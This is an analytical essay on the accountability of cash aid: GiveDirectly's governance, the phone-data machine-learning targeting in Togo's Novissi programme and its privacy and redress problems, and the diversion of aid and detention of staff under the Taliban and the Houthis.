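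The trustees of GiveDirectly's British sister charity also relied on other people's checks. GiveDirectly UK's *Trustees’ Annual Report and Audited Financial Statements* (2023) cites GiveWell's assessment and vetting by funders such as USAID and Britain's foreign ministry. The trustees approved the report in October 2024, and it does not mention the theft. The omission is defensible because all the grants in the report went to Rwanda. But Niehaus is one of the three trustees and can appoint and remove the others, so the board is not well placed to challenge the American charity.

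In Congo, the prosecutor could have brought a public case, but only after learning of the theft from the charity, a victim or a journalist. None of the American or British rules would have required GiveDirectly to tell the families in South Kivu what had happened to their money.

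## Togo's Novissi, a state programme that used an outside charity and algorithms

GiveDirectly joined a state programme in Togo, a West African country of about eight million people, whereas in Congo it ran its own programme and turned to the state only when it needed a prosecutor. Togo's programme, Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewe language), sent emergency cash to more than 920,000 people, about a quarter of the country's adults, between April 2020 and August 2021. The government launched the programme, ran it and took complaints. Outsiders paid for part of it and determined who was poor enough to qualify in rural areas.

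### Who paid and who decided

Togo recorded its first case of Covid-19 on 6 March 2020 and launched Novissi on 8 April. *Novissi Togo* (Lawson, Koudeka and colleagues, 2023), a case study written jointly by the government and the World Bank, reports that the ministry for the digital economy designed the scheme in ten days. Cina Lawson, the study's first author, was the minister in charge, so its praise for the scheme deserves some scepticism, but it explains in detail who did what.

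Many governments added people to existing cash programmes or databases. Okamura, Ohlenburg and Tesliuc note in a World Bank review that countries without them were severely limited in how they could respond. Togo had no register of poor households, and its last census, in 2011, had not asked about income. But the electoral commission had just registered 3.6 million people for the presidential election of February 2020, about 87 percent of adults by its own count. The voter roll listed each person's occupation and where they lived.

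The government used this roll to decide who could get the money. An applicant dialled a short code on a basic phone and typed a voter number and surname. The system checked whether she lived in an area under a state of emergency and had one of 2,328 jobs that the government counted as informal, such as hairdresser or driver. If so, the first payment reached her phone within minutes. Women got 12,250 francs a month (about $22.50) and men 10,500 (about $20), because women tend to be poorer and more often pay for a household's basic needs. The phone companies opened a mobile-money account for anyone who lacked one. On the first day the system received 4.4 million attempts to register, more than the number of voters on the roll.

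Novissi left out local administration. District officials did not visit applicants, and village committees did not draw up the list of recipients. Elected committees drew up the list in the Tanzanian scheme that raised people's trust in their leaders. Community leaders in Togo helped advertise the programme but could not add anyone to the list.

| | Urban stage | Rural stage |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April 2020 to March 2021 | November 2020 to August 2021 |
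| Funding | Government, with a French grant | GiveDirectly |
| Choosing recipients | Government, from the voter roll | Government rules, researchers' list |
| Delivery | Finance ministry, through phone companies | GiveDirectly's money, through the government's system |
| Complaints | Government hotline | Government hotline, plus GiveDirectly's calls |
| People paid | 819,972 | 138,531 |
| Cost | $23.9 million | $10 million |

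The recipient counts for the two stages add up to more than the programme's total of 920,000, presumably because some people received money in both. The World Bank paid for phone surveys, equipment and auditing. During the rural stage, outsiders had a large part in two of the four functions, funding the scheme and choosing recipients, while the government kept its name on the scheme and controlled the system. GiveDirectly describes the programme as government-led.

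### How the researchers found the rural poor

The urban rule was of little use in villages, where most people have similar jobs. GiveDirectly's money would cover about 57,000 people in the first rural phase, roughly a tenth of the citizens in the places the government wanted to reach. A team of economists and computer scientists, mostly from American universities, offered to identify the poorest citizens in those places without visiting anyone. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the method.

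The researchers began with wealth estimates for each 2.4-kilometre square of land. These came from a computer model that earlier work had trained on household surveys to recognise signs of wealth, such as metal roofs and good roads, in satellite images and similar data. The team averaged the estimates within each canton, Togo's smallest administrative unit, giving populous squares more weight, and ranked all 397 cantons. The government decided to work in the poorest 100, a number it thought would favour poor places without concentrating the money in a few regions.

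To find out how poor individual people were, interviewers completed 8,915 phone interviews in September 2020 with people thought to live in those cantons. They asked about possessions, education and children, because a full survey of what a family consumes takes hours. The researchers then estimated daily consumption from the answers, using a formula they had fitted to a national survey from 2018 and 2019. This kind of formula, called a proxy means test, is a standard tool where governments lack data on people's incomes.

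Togo's two phone companies then supplied records of calls, texts, data use and mobile-money payments. The records showed whom a subscriber had contacted, when, and through which phone mast, but not the content of calls or texts. The researchers used them to calculate roughly a thousand measures for each subscriber, such as the number of international calls and the average mobile-money balance. They trained a model to predict the survey estimates from these measures, then used it to score all of the country's phone subscribers, about 5.7 million people.

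Most of the predictions' accuracy came from where people made their calls. Predictions based on location alone had a correlation of 0.35 with the survey estimates, compared with 0.41 for predictions that used all the data.

The researchers calculated that GiveDirectly's money would cover 29 percent of the people who registered, so they set the cut-off at the poorest 29 percent, which meant a predicted consumption of about $1.25 a day. They gave the government a list of the phone numbers below the cut-off. When someone from an eligible canton dialled in, the system checked the number against this list. Women received about $15 in each of five instalments and men about $12. In April 2021 the programme expanded to the next 100 cantons.

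### How many of the poorest it reached

In a hypothetical group of 345 phone users from the poorest cantons, the poorest 29 percent would be 100 people. If the budget covered 100 people, a perfect rule would pay only those 100. Aiken and colleagues used their survey to simulate how different rules would have done, and repeated the exercise for a hypothetical nationwide programme.

| Rule for choosing 100 people to pay | Of the 100 poorest, reached in the poorest cantons | Reached in a nationwide programme |
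|---|---|---|
| Informal workers (the original rule) | 22 | 24 |
| A lottery | 30 | 29 |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 32 | 40 |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 33 | 48 |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 39 | 45 |
| Farm workers | 41 | 52 |
| Phone model | 47 | 50 |
| Proxy means test with a full register | No data | 63 |

The phone model reached 47 of the 100, and the other 53 payments went to people who were somewhat better off. Most of those 53 were probably still poor, since 76 percent of the people in the survey lived on less than $1.90 a day. The original rule reached fewer of the 100 than a lottery would have, but the government had designed it for people who had lost work in the lockdown, and they were often not the poorest.

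GiveDirectly says the phone model got aid to 4,000 to 8,000 more people who needed it than the alternatives would have. This estimate follows from the model's lead over the two geographic rules in the table, which was 8 to 14 people in every 100, and from the 57,000 people paid in the first rural phase.

The phone model compares less well with a rule of paying only farm workers. That rule would have reached 41 of the 100, six fewer than the model, which used the phone records of 5.7 million people. Across the whole country, the rule would have done slightly better than the model. The researchers devised it for comparison and the government had not considered it, but the voter roll already listed people's jobs. The government could also have explained this simpler rule in one sentence.

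The count of 47 depends on an estimate, because the researchers used the proxy formula to judge who was truly poor. That formula explained about 48 percent of the variation in consumption across the country, and a version fitted to rural households alone explained only 17 percent. Some of the people the phone model appeared to miss, and some of those it appeared to find, may therefore not have been among the poorest.

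### People without a phone history

The figure of 47 is also based only on people who already used a phone. In the 2018–2019 survey, only half of rural adults owned one (71 percent of men and 33 percent of women). Organisers tried to reduce this problem by letting people put their own SIM card in someone else's phone. But the model could score only cards that had been used to call or text between March and September 2020, and 27 percent of registrations that November and December came from cards with no such record. Some of these were probably spare cards in families that had already applied. Even the poorest people had no score if they bought a SIM card in order to apply.

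About 529,000 voters lived in the first 100 cantons, and about 154,000 people registered. The registration menu required basic reading, and people who completed it needed four attempts on average.

Aiken and colleagues found no sign that the model ranked women or members of particular ethnic groups as richer than they were, but they could check only people whose phone records they had. Women still made up 52 percent of rural recipients, perhaps because the higher payment for women gave families a reason to register them.

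Phone sharing also makes the scores less reliable, because a record that mixes two people's calls is a poor guide to how poor either of them is. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (Aiken, Thakur and Blumenstock, 2021) uses the programme's data to study the practice, and Lawson and colleagues cite its estimate that people share 22 percent of SIM cards.

The scores also go out of date. When the researchers tested the method with data about 18 months old, the share of payments going to the right people (precision) fell by 10 to 14 percent, or 5 to 7 payments in every 100. That drop removes nearly all of the model's advantage over geographic rules. One in five of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network the year before. A government that reuses the method needs a new survey and new records each time.

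In the nationwide simulation, a full register of households would have reached 63 percent of the poorest, against 50 percent for phone scores. The 63 percent is a best case, because the researchers built and tested the register's formula on the same survey, and real registers go out of date. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* puts the usual cost of screening for a register at $10 to $50 per household. If 29 percent of households qualify, an agency has to screen more than three to find one, which costs roughly $35 to $170. Novissi's rural recipients got $60 to $75 each. Phone scores can therefore be the better use of money for short emergency payments, even though they are less accurate. A pension that runs for years can easily bear the cost of a survey.

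A follow-up study of four countries found that phone records predict lasting poverty better than they predict changeable conditions such as hunger, according to J-PAL. That is a problem for a pandemic programme, which needs to reach people who have suddenly lost income. The proxy formula had the same bias because it relied on possessions and family size. It would have rated a trader who lost her income in the lockdown but still owned a motorcycle as no poorer than before.

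### Who could explain a refusal

Suppose that Grace, the hypothetical widow, lives in one of Togo's 100 poorest cantons. She dials the code, types in her details and gets a message that she has registered, but then hears nothing more. Lawson and colleagues report that the system did not notify people it turned down, because they might qualify later if the rules changed. Hotline operators told those who called that they could still be considered. Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, report instead that such people received a text saying they were not eligible at this time. Neither account mentions applicants being told why.

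Nobody Grace could contact was able to explain why her number was missing from the list. The hotline staff worked from a guide to common questions. The ministry knew only that the number was missing, and GiveDirectly had not seen the scores either. The researchers had the scores, but they had signed confidentiality agreements with the phone companies. Even they would have struggled to explain her score, because the model added up many small calculations on hundreds of measures. If a field worker had wrongly recorded an iron roof, Grace could have pointed to her thatch, but she had no comparable way to dispute a score calculated from her calls.

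The hotline did work for other problems. In the early weeks, some polling stations still displayed the voter lists from February, so people could apply with a neighbour's number. Callers reported the fraud, and the ministry began asking for a second code printed only on the voter's own card. Lawson and colleagues describe daily reports on complaints and an outside auditor, Ernst & Young, which checked payments against the rules each day, but they mention no way for an applicant to have a poverty score reviewed.

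Wrong refusals were common. Of every 100 of the poorest people who had a voter card and managed to register, the model selected 61, which was better than its overall result, and turned down 39. People could get redress for a stolen payment but not for a wrong refusal.

U4's *Covid-19, cash transfers, and corruption*, a 2020 brief from an anti-corruption research centre, advised donors to insist on simple and unambiguous criteria, because people who know the rule can claim their money or report problems. Novissi's rural rule did not meet that standard. But the brief also warned that local bosses manipulate lists of recipients and demand a cut, and manipulating the list was much harder when nobody in the village could see or influence the rule. No field worker handled the SIM cards, as the thieves in South Kivu had. For a scheme that lasted a few months, protection from local bosses may have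 been worth using a rule that villagers could not see. In a permanent programme, people the model misjudged would go without year after year.

### Who agreed to the use of the phone records

The researchers asked the people they surveyed for consent, and the registration menu asked applicants to let the programme use their data. The team scored the several million other subscribers before they had heard of the rural programme, if they ever did. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers*, the research team's own summary from January 2021, says the team collected consent "whenever possible". The team scored about 40 subscribers for every person the rural stage eventually paid.

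The main safeguard was to keep the phone records within the research team. The University of California, Berkeley, signed agreements with each phone company, and its ethics committee reviewed the work. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes before the analysis and kept the data on the university's servers. Neither the government nor GiveDirectly received the records or the scores.

The government received the list of phone numbers below the line, about 750,000 by Lawson and colleagues' count. It therefore knew which subscribers the model classified as very poor, including many who had never applied. Aiken and colleagues concede that someone with bad intentions can often work out who is behind some of the codes in data like these. The arrangement protected the Togolese from their own state by giving their records to a foreign university, over which they had even less influence.

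Kahn and colleagues first interviewed rural Togolese by phone. The interviews went badly because people did not know what phone companies recorded, and some believed the records included the words of their calls. This casts doubt on how much people understood when they gave consent through a phone menu. The researchers then printed picture cards to explain the records and, in early 2023, interviewed 32 people in three villages about privacy.

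The villagers worried mostly about people they knew. Fourteen mentioned shame if others learned how poor they were, and nine mentioned the envy of neighbours, which several feared would lead to witchcraft. Both men and women wanted to hide money from their spouses. Of the 15 who discussed phone records in detail, 11 were concerned about people nearby seeing them but largely untroubled by the government seeing them. One man said the government could know about his payments because "they can't envy me". Only one, a 60-year-old whom the study calls Djidula, feared surveillance, saying a person with a phone "has nowhere to hide".

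Thirteen people also heard stories about how the government might use the records. All of them accepted using the records to find poor people, but rejected using them to force poor people to work or to punish people who did not practise a religion. Ten said the records could mislead. One woman noted that money in a person's account may belong to somebody else, which is also a problem with shared SIM cards.

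These interviews suggest that scoring without consent offended fewer people than outside critics expected, but they are weak evidence that it was acceptable. Many of those interviewed at first took the researchers for Novissi staff, and 15 of the 32 had received money from the programme. Village officials helped to recruit them, and many talked in public, in a country where criticising the government may carry risks. Two of the paper's five authors had also worked on the targeting model. Critics of such projects worry mainly that a government that has used phone records to find the poor may later want to use them to find its opponents, which villagers who have seen only the first use have little reason to fear.

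Lawson and colleagues accept that people do not expect their phone habits to be used to measure their poverty. They propose that future schemes let people opt in or out. An opt-out would at least give subscribers a say, but an opt-in would probably limit the method to people who had heard of it and so make it much slower.

### Cash and a ruling family

President Faure Gnassingbé has led Togo since 2005, when his father died after 38 years in power. The opposition has contested every election he has won. He also led the committee of ministers that set the rules for Novissi's state-funded payments, and the official case study calls his political leadership key to its success. Foreign donors who paid for the scheme may therefore have helped him politically.

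In *How international aid inadvertently props up autocratic regimes*, Maschhaupt and El Assal accept that cash aid improves recipients' lives, but argue that its scale and visibility help rulers who hold elections while restricting their opponents. In their view, donor money for such schemes makes a regime look better, weakens civil society and reduces the pressure for reform. Their main example is Egypt, where a cash programme backed by the World Bank reaches nearly four million families by its own figures. The programme accompanied cuts to food and fuel subsidies, and they argue that it now softens the effects of austerity while the government suppresses dissent.

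The cases studied are Egypt, Ethiopia and Uganda, so they are not evidence about Togo, and they exclude programmes that charities run independently. Novissi's rural stage falls between the two kinds of programme because it delivered a charity's money under the government's name. The mechanism is plausible there, since most research on government cash finds that it wins support for politicians in office. But Uganda's grants to young people seem to have cost the ruling party votes. Novissi's payments were small and brief, and they began after the 2020 election, so they could not have bought votes in it. No published study appears to have measured their effect on Togolese politics.

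The design gave the government some political advantages, even if it never used them. Only people on the voter roll could apply, which excluded foreign residents and anyone who had refused to register for the election in protest. Kahn and colleagues note that support for the government in Togo tends to follow region and ethnicity, which makes any choice of districts sensitive. The satellite ranking limited the government's discretion over that choice. Still, Aiken and colleagues found that purely geographic rules produced the largest imbalances between social groups, and choosing the 100 poorest cantons was such a rule.

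Money that passed through the state did face some scrutiny in Togo. In early 2023 the country's Court of Auditors reported on the government's Covid fund, which had spent 108 billion francs (€165 million) in 2020. Africanews' *Togo in uproar* (2023) said the auditors had found that the commerce ministry spent €13 million on rice with no trace of an order, and that cash transfers sometimes went to ineligible people. Those transfers were very probably Novissi's, as it was the main cash scheme that year. Nathaniel Olympio, an opposition politician, counted irregularities worth 39 billion francs and asked what the president would do about them, according to Global Voices' *Reports on COVID fund management show scale of corruption in Africa* (2023). The government replied that its pandemic spending was "compliant, regular and sincere" and attributed any ineligible spending to the urgency of the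 crisis, as Africanews' *Togo's Covid-19 fund scandal* (2023) reported.

The auditors could publish their findings and the opposition could protest, but the president decided on penalties, and his own government was under criticism. The International Budget Partnership's *Togo's Gender-Sensitive Cash Transfer Program* had presented Novissi as a model of openness and accountability that other governments could copy. The rural money, which went from GiveDirectly to the phone companies without passing through the state, drew less domestic scrutiny.

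U4 recommends that donors send such money through governments wherever possible, because governments are responsible for their citizens, but bypass them when the risk of abuse is too high. GiveDirectly compromised in Togo by using the government's system without handing the government the cash. This limited the chance of theft but left the ruling party free to take the credit.

### What remained after the payments stopped

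The rural stage included a randomised trial, in which interviewers surveyed about 12,500 people by phone in April and May 2021. Recipients had more secure access to food, better mental health and a higher opinion of their own economic position than people in the comparison group, according to J-PAL's summary of the results, which the researchers published in 2025. The gains came from five small payments and were measured around the time the first group's payments ended, so the results don't show how long the gains lasted. Everyone in the trial had a phone and a low score, so the results also don't show what the money would have done for the poor people the model missed.

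Novissi also created about 170,000 new mobile-money accounts by January 2021, though most recipients withdrew their money as cash within two days.

It is less clear whether Togo kept the system. The World Bank's *Prioritizing the poorest and most vulnerable in West Africa* (2021) describes a plan to build the Novissi platform into the Bank's existing safety-net project in Togo, as a "central building block" of a national programme that could respond to emergencies. J-PAL now says that the platform has become a central building block of that $29 million project, but its wording is so close to the Bank's plan that it may only repeat it. Neither the Bank nor J-PAL says that Togo has scored phone records again since 2021. Lawson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the phone companies had shared their records as an exception because of the pandemic, and that Togo had yet to find a lasting arrangement.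 By then the government was focusing on a national identity system and a proper register of households, with $72 million from the World Bank.

GiveDirectly has used versions of the Novissi method in Bangladesh and Congo, and in 2025 in the Malawian city of Mzuzu, where it reached 12,800 poor households. According to J-PAL, GiveDirectly cut the time needed to deliver aid there from nine months to three and a half, and its operating costs by 40 percent.

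## Cash aid under the Taliban and the Houthis

The donors behind Togo's Novissi let their money go out under the government's name. Few would do the same for the Taliban, who retook Afghanistan in August 2021, or the Houthis, the armed movement that has held Yemen's capital, Sanaa, since 2014. Both are de facto authorities, meaning they govern territory without being widely recognized as its lawful government. Donors want to feed people in these territories without funding either group.

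Bypassing the Taliban and the Houthis is difficult because they control most of what a cash aid scheme needs. They license the payment company, issue travel permits to staff, run the checkpoints and can find out which families have just received aid.

### Rerouting aid after August 2021

Before the Taliban takeover, foreign aid covered 75 percent of the Afghan government's spending and equalled 40 percent of GDP, according to *Digital Humanitarian Payments to Vulnerable Afghans* by Callen, Fajardo-Steinhäuser and colleagues. Donors then stopped that support, and foreign governments froze the central bank's reserves. By the end of 2022, the economy had probably shrunk by about a third, and about half the population faced acute hunger.

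Donors kept funding aid to Afghanistan, almost all of it humanitarian, but they paid UN agencies and NGOs instead of the government. *A Broken Aid System* (2025), a report by SIGAR, the US government's watchdog for its spending in Afghanistan, puts the total at $10.72 billion between August 2021 and April 2025. The United States gave 36 percent of it. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) received more than any other organisation. In October 2022 it distributed 69,000 tonnes of food and $23.7 million in cash, and reached 9 million people.

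Because Afghanistan's central bank could not use its reserves, the UN bought dollars abroad and flew them to Kabul, tens of millions a week in late 2022. By January 2024 it had brought in more than $2.9 billion. SIGAR found that the shipments steadied the Afghan economy but also benefited the Taliban, because dollars ended up in the central bank, which the Taliban control and no international body now oversees.

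### A trial of phone payments to 2,409 women

Callen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Digital Aid Deliver During Humanitarian Crises?*, tested whether donors could deliver aid better by paying people through their phones. A private foundation provided the money, and an American nonprofit, Uplift Afghanistan, managed it. An Afghan NGO worked with elected neighbourhood councils to choose the recipients. Residents, elders and mullahs met to sort local households from well-off to very poor, and the councils nominated women from the poorest group, most of them heads of households.

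These councils had a better claim to decide who was poor than either the Taliban or a foreign donor, because local people had elected them. But in keeping the Taliban out of that decision, the scheme still relied on a state, because the previous government had set up the councils from 2004 to manage development grants.

HesabPay, an Afghan payments company, handled the payments. A woman with a basic phone got a card with a QR code. To buy something, she had the shopkeeper scan the card and then confirmed the purchase on her phone. She could spend the money at any registered shop but could not withdraw it as cash. The team first tried to enrol women entirely by phone, but most struggled to open an account or spend anything. So in September 2022 it held meetings of about 50 women, where each woman opened an account and made a test purchase. Some came with male relatives because of restrictions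 on women's movement.

The researchers then randomly chose 1,208 of the women to receive four payments of 4,000 afghanis (about $45), one every two weeks from 6 November 2022. The other 1,201 received the same payments from 1 January 2023. All the women knew that they would get the money eventually, but not when. Female interviewers phoned both groups so that the researchers could compare them during the eight weeks when only the first group was being paid.

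Nearly everyone in the trial could use the system. All but three of the 1,208 women spent some of their money, and together they spent 98 percent of it within the eight weeks. Eighty percent said they preferred 4,000 afghanis on the phone to 3,900 in cash.

Recipients also ate better and felt better. They skipped meals on 0.76 fewer days a week than the women still waiting for payments, and their children were 11.7 percentage points less likely to have skipped meals in the past week. The share who said they were happy rose by 28 percentage points. The improvement in mood disappeared as soon as the payments stopped, while a smaller improvement in diet lasted at least two months.

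The third result, on diversion, matters most to the question of bypassing the state. Interviewers asked each woman whether officials or community leaders had asked her, or anyone she knew, for money, food or other help. Twenty-seven recipients said yes to some version of the question, compared with 21 of the women who had not yet been paid. Since frightened women might have said no, the researchers also ran a list experiment. Some women heard a short list of statements, others heard the same list plus a statement about such demands, and each woman reported only how many applied to her. Women who heard the longer list did not report higher numbers, so probably few were hiding anything. Interviewers also reached 19 of the 26 shopkeepers who had handled the test purchases, and none reported paying unofficial taxes.

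Finally, delivery was cheap. Recruiting and paying the women cost 6.7 cents per dollar transferred, compared with the WFP's worldwide average of 17 cents for cash aid. The comparison probably overstates the savings, because the trial worked in three cities with plenty of registered shops. The team's first estimate, of 6 cents, also left out its partners' fixed costs.

Before the results were out, the team had asked 91 academics, officials and aid workers what they expected.

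| Outcome | Experts' average prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Women who used the payments | 43 percent | 99.75 percent |
| Women whom officials or local leaders asked for help | 40 percent | About 2 percent |
| Recipients' meals of only bread and tea, per week | 10.3 | 12.0 |
| Cost of delivering a dollar | 10.65 cents | 6.7 cents |

The experts were far too pessimistic about the phones and the Taliban, and they slightly overestimated how much $45 would help a hungry household.

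The result on diversion is convincing for a small scheme but may not hold for a larger one. The trial sent out about $430,000, and women interviewed afterwards suggested that officials had left them alone because they were too poor to be worth asking for money. The WFP has since drawn on the trial to extend HesabPay payments to more than 100,000 households. At the trial's rate of $180 each, that would come to over $18 million, enough to be worth diverting. Callen and colleagues accept that a bigger programme might attract a tax on the payment company. They think one negotiated tax would do less damage than many local demands. Economic theory supports this, but the tax would also mean paying the Taliban openly.

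The trial still needed the Taliban's consent. The councils told local officials about the scheme but gave them no say over the list. However, the researchers write that working with these women required approval from the de facto authorities. HesabPay also operates under a licence from the central bank.

### How the Taliban can still take a share

Callen and colleagues looked for theft from recipients, shopkeepers and the payment company, and for interference with the recipient list. A government can also profit from aid in other ways, several of them legal. For example, shopkeepers pay ordinary sales tax on whatever recipients buy. In May 2024 SIGAR reported that organisations using American money had paid the Taliban at least $10.9 million in taxes, fees, duties and utility bills. American law allows these payments when aid cannot get through otherwise.

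That is less than 0.3 percent of the $3.83 billion that the United States had given by April 2025. The figure is a minimum, because UN agencies had not collected data on what their partners paid. At the other extreme, one organisation told SIGAR that "maybe around 30 to 40 percent" of donor money reached the population after taxes, fees, bribes and extortion. These estimates are too far apart to say with confidence how much the Taliban take.

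Exchange rates offer a less visible way to divert aid. Suppose a dollar buys 80 afghanis in the market but an aid agency has to change its money at 72. For every $100, the agency gets 7,200 afghanis instead of 8,000, and whoever controls the exchange keeps the difference. SIGAR says the Taliban may have profited from exchange rates and rigged currency auctions, but does not claim proof. Paying recipients by phone does not prevent this loss because it happens before the money reaches them, and interviews with recipients would not reveal it.

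Permits give the Taliban influence over who works where. According to SIGAR, they decide which NGOs may operate, insist that those NGOs hire firms and people with Taliban connections, and push aid towards Pashtun communities and away from Hazaras and Tajiks. Sources told SIGAR that an employee of an Afghan NGO was killed for exposing the diversion of food to Taliban training camps, but SIGAR could not confirm who killed him. As American projects closed in 2025, USAID reported that armed Taliban intelligence units had entered its partners' compounds and seized equipment and cash, though SIGAR found conflicting reports of such seizures, according to RFE/RL.

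In December 2022, as the trial's first group was receiving its last payments, the Taliban barred Afghan women from working for NGOs, and in 2023 they extended the ban to the UN. Women there are expected to be interviewed by other women, so an agency without female staff struggles to find widows in need and struggles even more to hear their complaints. This is less of a problem for a scheme that needs one meeting and then runs by phone than for one that hands out food every month.

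A Taliban spokesman, Hamdullah Fitrat, denied SIGAR's findings and said that aid organisations distribute aid independently. The Star's *Taliban use force to divert international aid, US watchdog says* (2025) reported that Reuters could not confirm the charges. Most of SIGAR's nearly 90 interviewees were, understandably, anonymous, which makes particular allegations hard to check, especially the claim that UN staff demanded bribes of between 5 and 50 percent of a contract. Still, the payments in the 2024 audit are not in doubt, so sending aid through NGOs doesn't cut the Taliban out completely.

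### The fight over lists in Yemen

In Yemen the main dispute has been over who decides which families are poor. From 2017 the World Bank financed emergency cash that UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, delivered to about 1.5 million households on both sides of the front line. UNICEF avoided the dispute by taking its recipients from the pre-war register of the Social Welfare Fund, a state programme whose payments the war had stopped. Both sides could accept the register more easily because neither had drawn it up for wartime purposes, but it missed people whom the war had made poor.

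The World Food Programme (WFP) had no such list for its food aid. In December 2018 it discovered that a local partner with Houthi connections was systematically diverting food, according to Arab News' *WFP, Houthis agree deal that could lift partial aid suspension* (2019). In 2019 the WFP complained publicly that Houthi leaders had blocked convoys and interfered with its choice of recipients. It wanted to register people biometrically, by recording physical features such as irises, fingerprints or faces.

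On a paper list, an official can invent names or enter one person five times. A biometric scan links each ration to one person, which exposes duplicates and invented names. It also moves control of the list from the local partner to whoever runs the database, which is why the two sides cared so much about it. Biometrics can't stop an official from deciding who gets to register or from taking the food afterwards. An armed group might also want a database of every hungry family in a war zone. *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen* (Welsh, 2019) presents the dispute as the latest of several over aid agencies' collection of such data. The company World later met similar objections when it scanned irises in Kenya.

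Talks stalled, and on 20 June 2019 the WFP announced a partial suspension of aid, affecting 850,000 people in Sanaa (World Food Program USA, *World Food Programme Begins Partial Suspension of Aid in Yemen*, 2019). David Beasley, then head of the agency, told the UN Security Council that the Houthis were taking food "from the mouths of hungry little boys and little girls". The Houthis denied this and made their own accusations against the WFP, according to Daily Sabah (2019).

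The World Food Programme and the Houthis signed an agreement on 3 August that the agency said would let it set up an independent process to identify and register families. Arab News reported in *UN resumes Sanaa aid distribution halted after Houthi thefts* that distribution in Sanaa resumed later that month after a two-month gap, with a plan to register 9 million people biometrically.

After the agreement, the WFP paused aid again in 2023, citing a shortage of money and its failure to agree with the Houthis on a smaller programme for the neediest families. Several people interviewed for Human Rights Watch's *Houthi Detentions Halting Aid in Crisis-Hit Yemen* (2026) said the pause also concerned recipient lists and the Houthis' use of aid to recruit fighters. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the Houthis had used food aid to force parents to hand over children as soldiers, and Human Rights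 Watch says its own research confirms the practice.

Aid groups also need the Houthis' permission to hold a workshop or to move staff to a project that the Houthis have already approved. Women's travel is subject to rules on male guardians, known as mahram restrictions, which one aid worker said hampered work in the north.

The WFP has now finished a new registration of more than 1.5 million people in the areas that Yemen's recognised government holds, partly to ration its remaining aid. The World Food Programme's *WFP Yemen Country Brief* (2026) reports that the emergency programme now aims to reach 1.7 million people in each cycle, half as many as its predecessor covered. In April 2026 the programme gave food to about 457,000 people and cash to about 98,000.

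### Detained staff and the end of UN work in the north

The safety of staff now matters more than the dispute over lists. The Houthis began a wave of arrests on 31 May 2024 and within a week had detained at least 13 UN employees and many people from other organisations. They detained at least eight more UN staff in January 2025, just after the United States announced that it would again designate them a terrorist organisation. One of those eight, a WFP employee, died in custody on 11 February. The UN suspended its work in Saada, a northern governorate.

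On 28 August 2025 an Israeli strike killed the Houthis' prime minister and several other ministers. Three days later the Houthis raided UN offices and detained at least 19 staff. Their leader, Abdulmalek al-Houthi, later accused a WFP "cell" of helping Israel to find the ministers. The Houthis have published no clear evidence for this. Their television channel presented videos as proof of spying, and the items shown included letters of recommendation from former employers.

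The WFP stopped work in the north after the August raids. In January 2026 it decided to end the contracts of its 365 remaining staff there, an official told AFP (The Standard, *World Food Programme terminates all staff contracts in Yemen*, 2026). By May the UN had suspended all its activities in Houthi areas, and the Houthis were holding 38 WFP employees and 35 from other UN agencies. UN staff, including Yemeni nationals, have immunity from legal process for their official acts, as the UN repeated in June (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for release of personnel detained by Houthis in Yemen*, 2026).

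The Houthis have ignored that immunity. Since 18 August they have sent at least eight aid or human rights workers for prosecution on spying charges that carry the death penalty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2026). In late October they released the body of a second UN employee, Mohammad el Shami, whom they had held since June 2024. His family said he had died about a month before anyone told them. The Houthis are holding more than 100 UN staff, aid workers and others, according to Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026).

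All the UN staff in detention are Yemenis. A rerouted aid programme depends on local people who, unlike its foreign managers, can't leave. One detainee is a public health expert whose wife said that the Houthis' own health ministry had approved every project he worked on. As in Uganda, approval from one part of the authorities did not protect people from another part.

### What the checks found, and who paid for it

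An agency that hands out aid under such rulers still has hotlines, visiting monitors and auditors to tell it what is going wrong.

| Check | What it found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Callen and colleagues' phone interviews with recipients | About 2 percent faced demands for help | The WFP adopted the method more widely |
| SIGAR's audit of American-funded partners | At least $10.9 million paid to the Taliban | Washington cited it when it ended aid |
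| The WFP's discovery in Houthi areas in 2018 | A local partner was diverting food | 850,000 people lost food aid for two months |

Hotlines are the only one of these checks that recipients can start themselves, but they are weakest where recipients need them most. An agency can trace a caller's lost payment, but it has no power over a local commander who demands half of her money, and she has to go on living under his rule. Few complaints may therefore mean only that people are afraid. GiveDirectly's staff also suppressed complaints in eastern Congo, but there the charity could remove those involved.

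Monitors can see a great deal, but only where the authorities let them go. The WFP counted 819 monitoring visits by its own staff and outside firms in Yemen in April 2026, but its brief doesn't report what they found. SIGAR recommended that American officials get full access to the UN's records and the right to make unannounced visits. It pointed out that emergency aid goes to the most dangerous places but is subject to fewer rules than ordinary development aid, so the United States often has the least oversight in the places where oversight is most needed.

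SIGAR also says problems stay hidden because donors proclaim zero tolerance of diversion but offer partners little help in dealing with it, so a partner that reports a theft risks losing its funding and access. Niehaus, GiveDirectly's co-founder, made a similar point about staff who are told to aim for zero fraud.

When a check does find that the Taliban or the Houthis are skimming aid, the agency's main sanction is to stop the aid. This ends the skimming, but families lose all of their aid.

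### Whether to stay or leave

The usual argument for staying is based on need. Afghans did not vote for the Taliban and can't vote them out, and the trial showed that small payments get food to women whom the Taliban have shut out of most work. Leaving also removes aid faster than anyone can replace it. The United States provided 43 percent of Afghanistan's humanitarian funding in the year before it stopped, according to Newsday. By April 2025 it had ended all but two of its programmes, and those two were for Afghan students studying online or abroad, as SIGAR (2025) reported.

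The State Department said it made the cuts "to mitigate Taliban interference". An official told Semafor that the turning point came when the administration increasingly recognized that the Taliban had begun to welcome American aid. The Taliban's welcome is weak evidence by itself, since almost any government would welcome food for its population. SIGAR argues more persuasively that aid lets hostile rulers spend less on social services and more on repression. If so, even a perfectly delivered payment helps them, because it meets a need they would otherwise have to meet or answer for.

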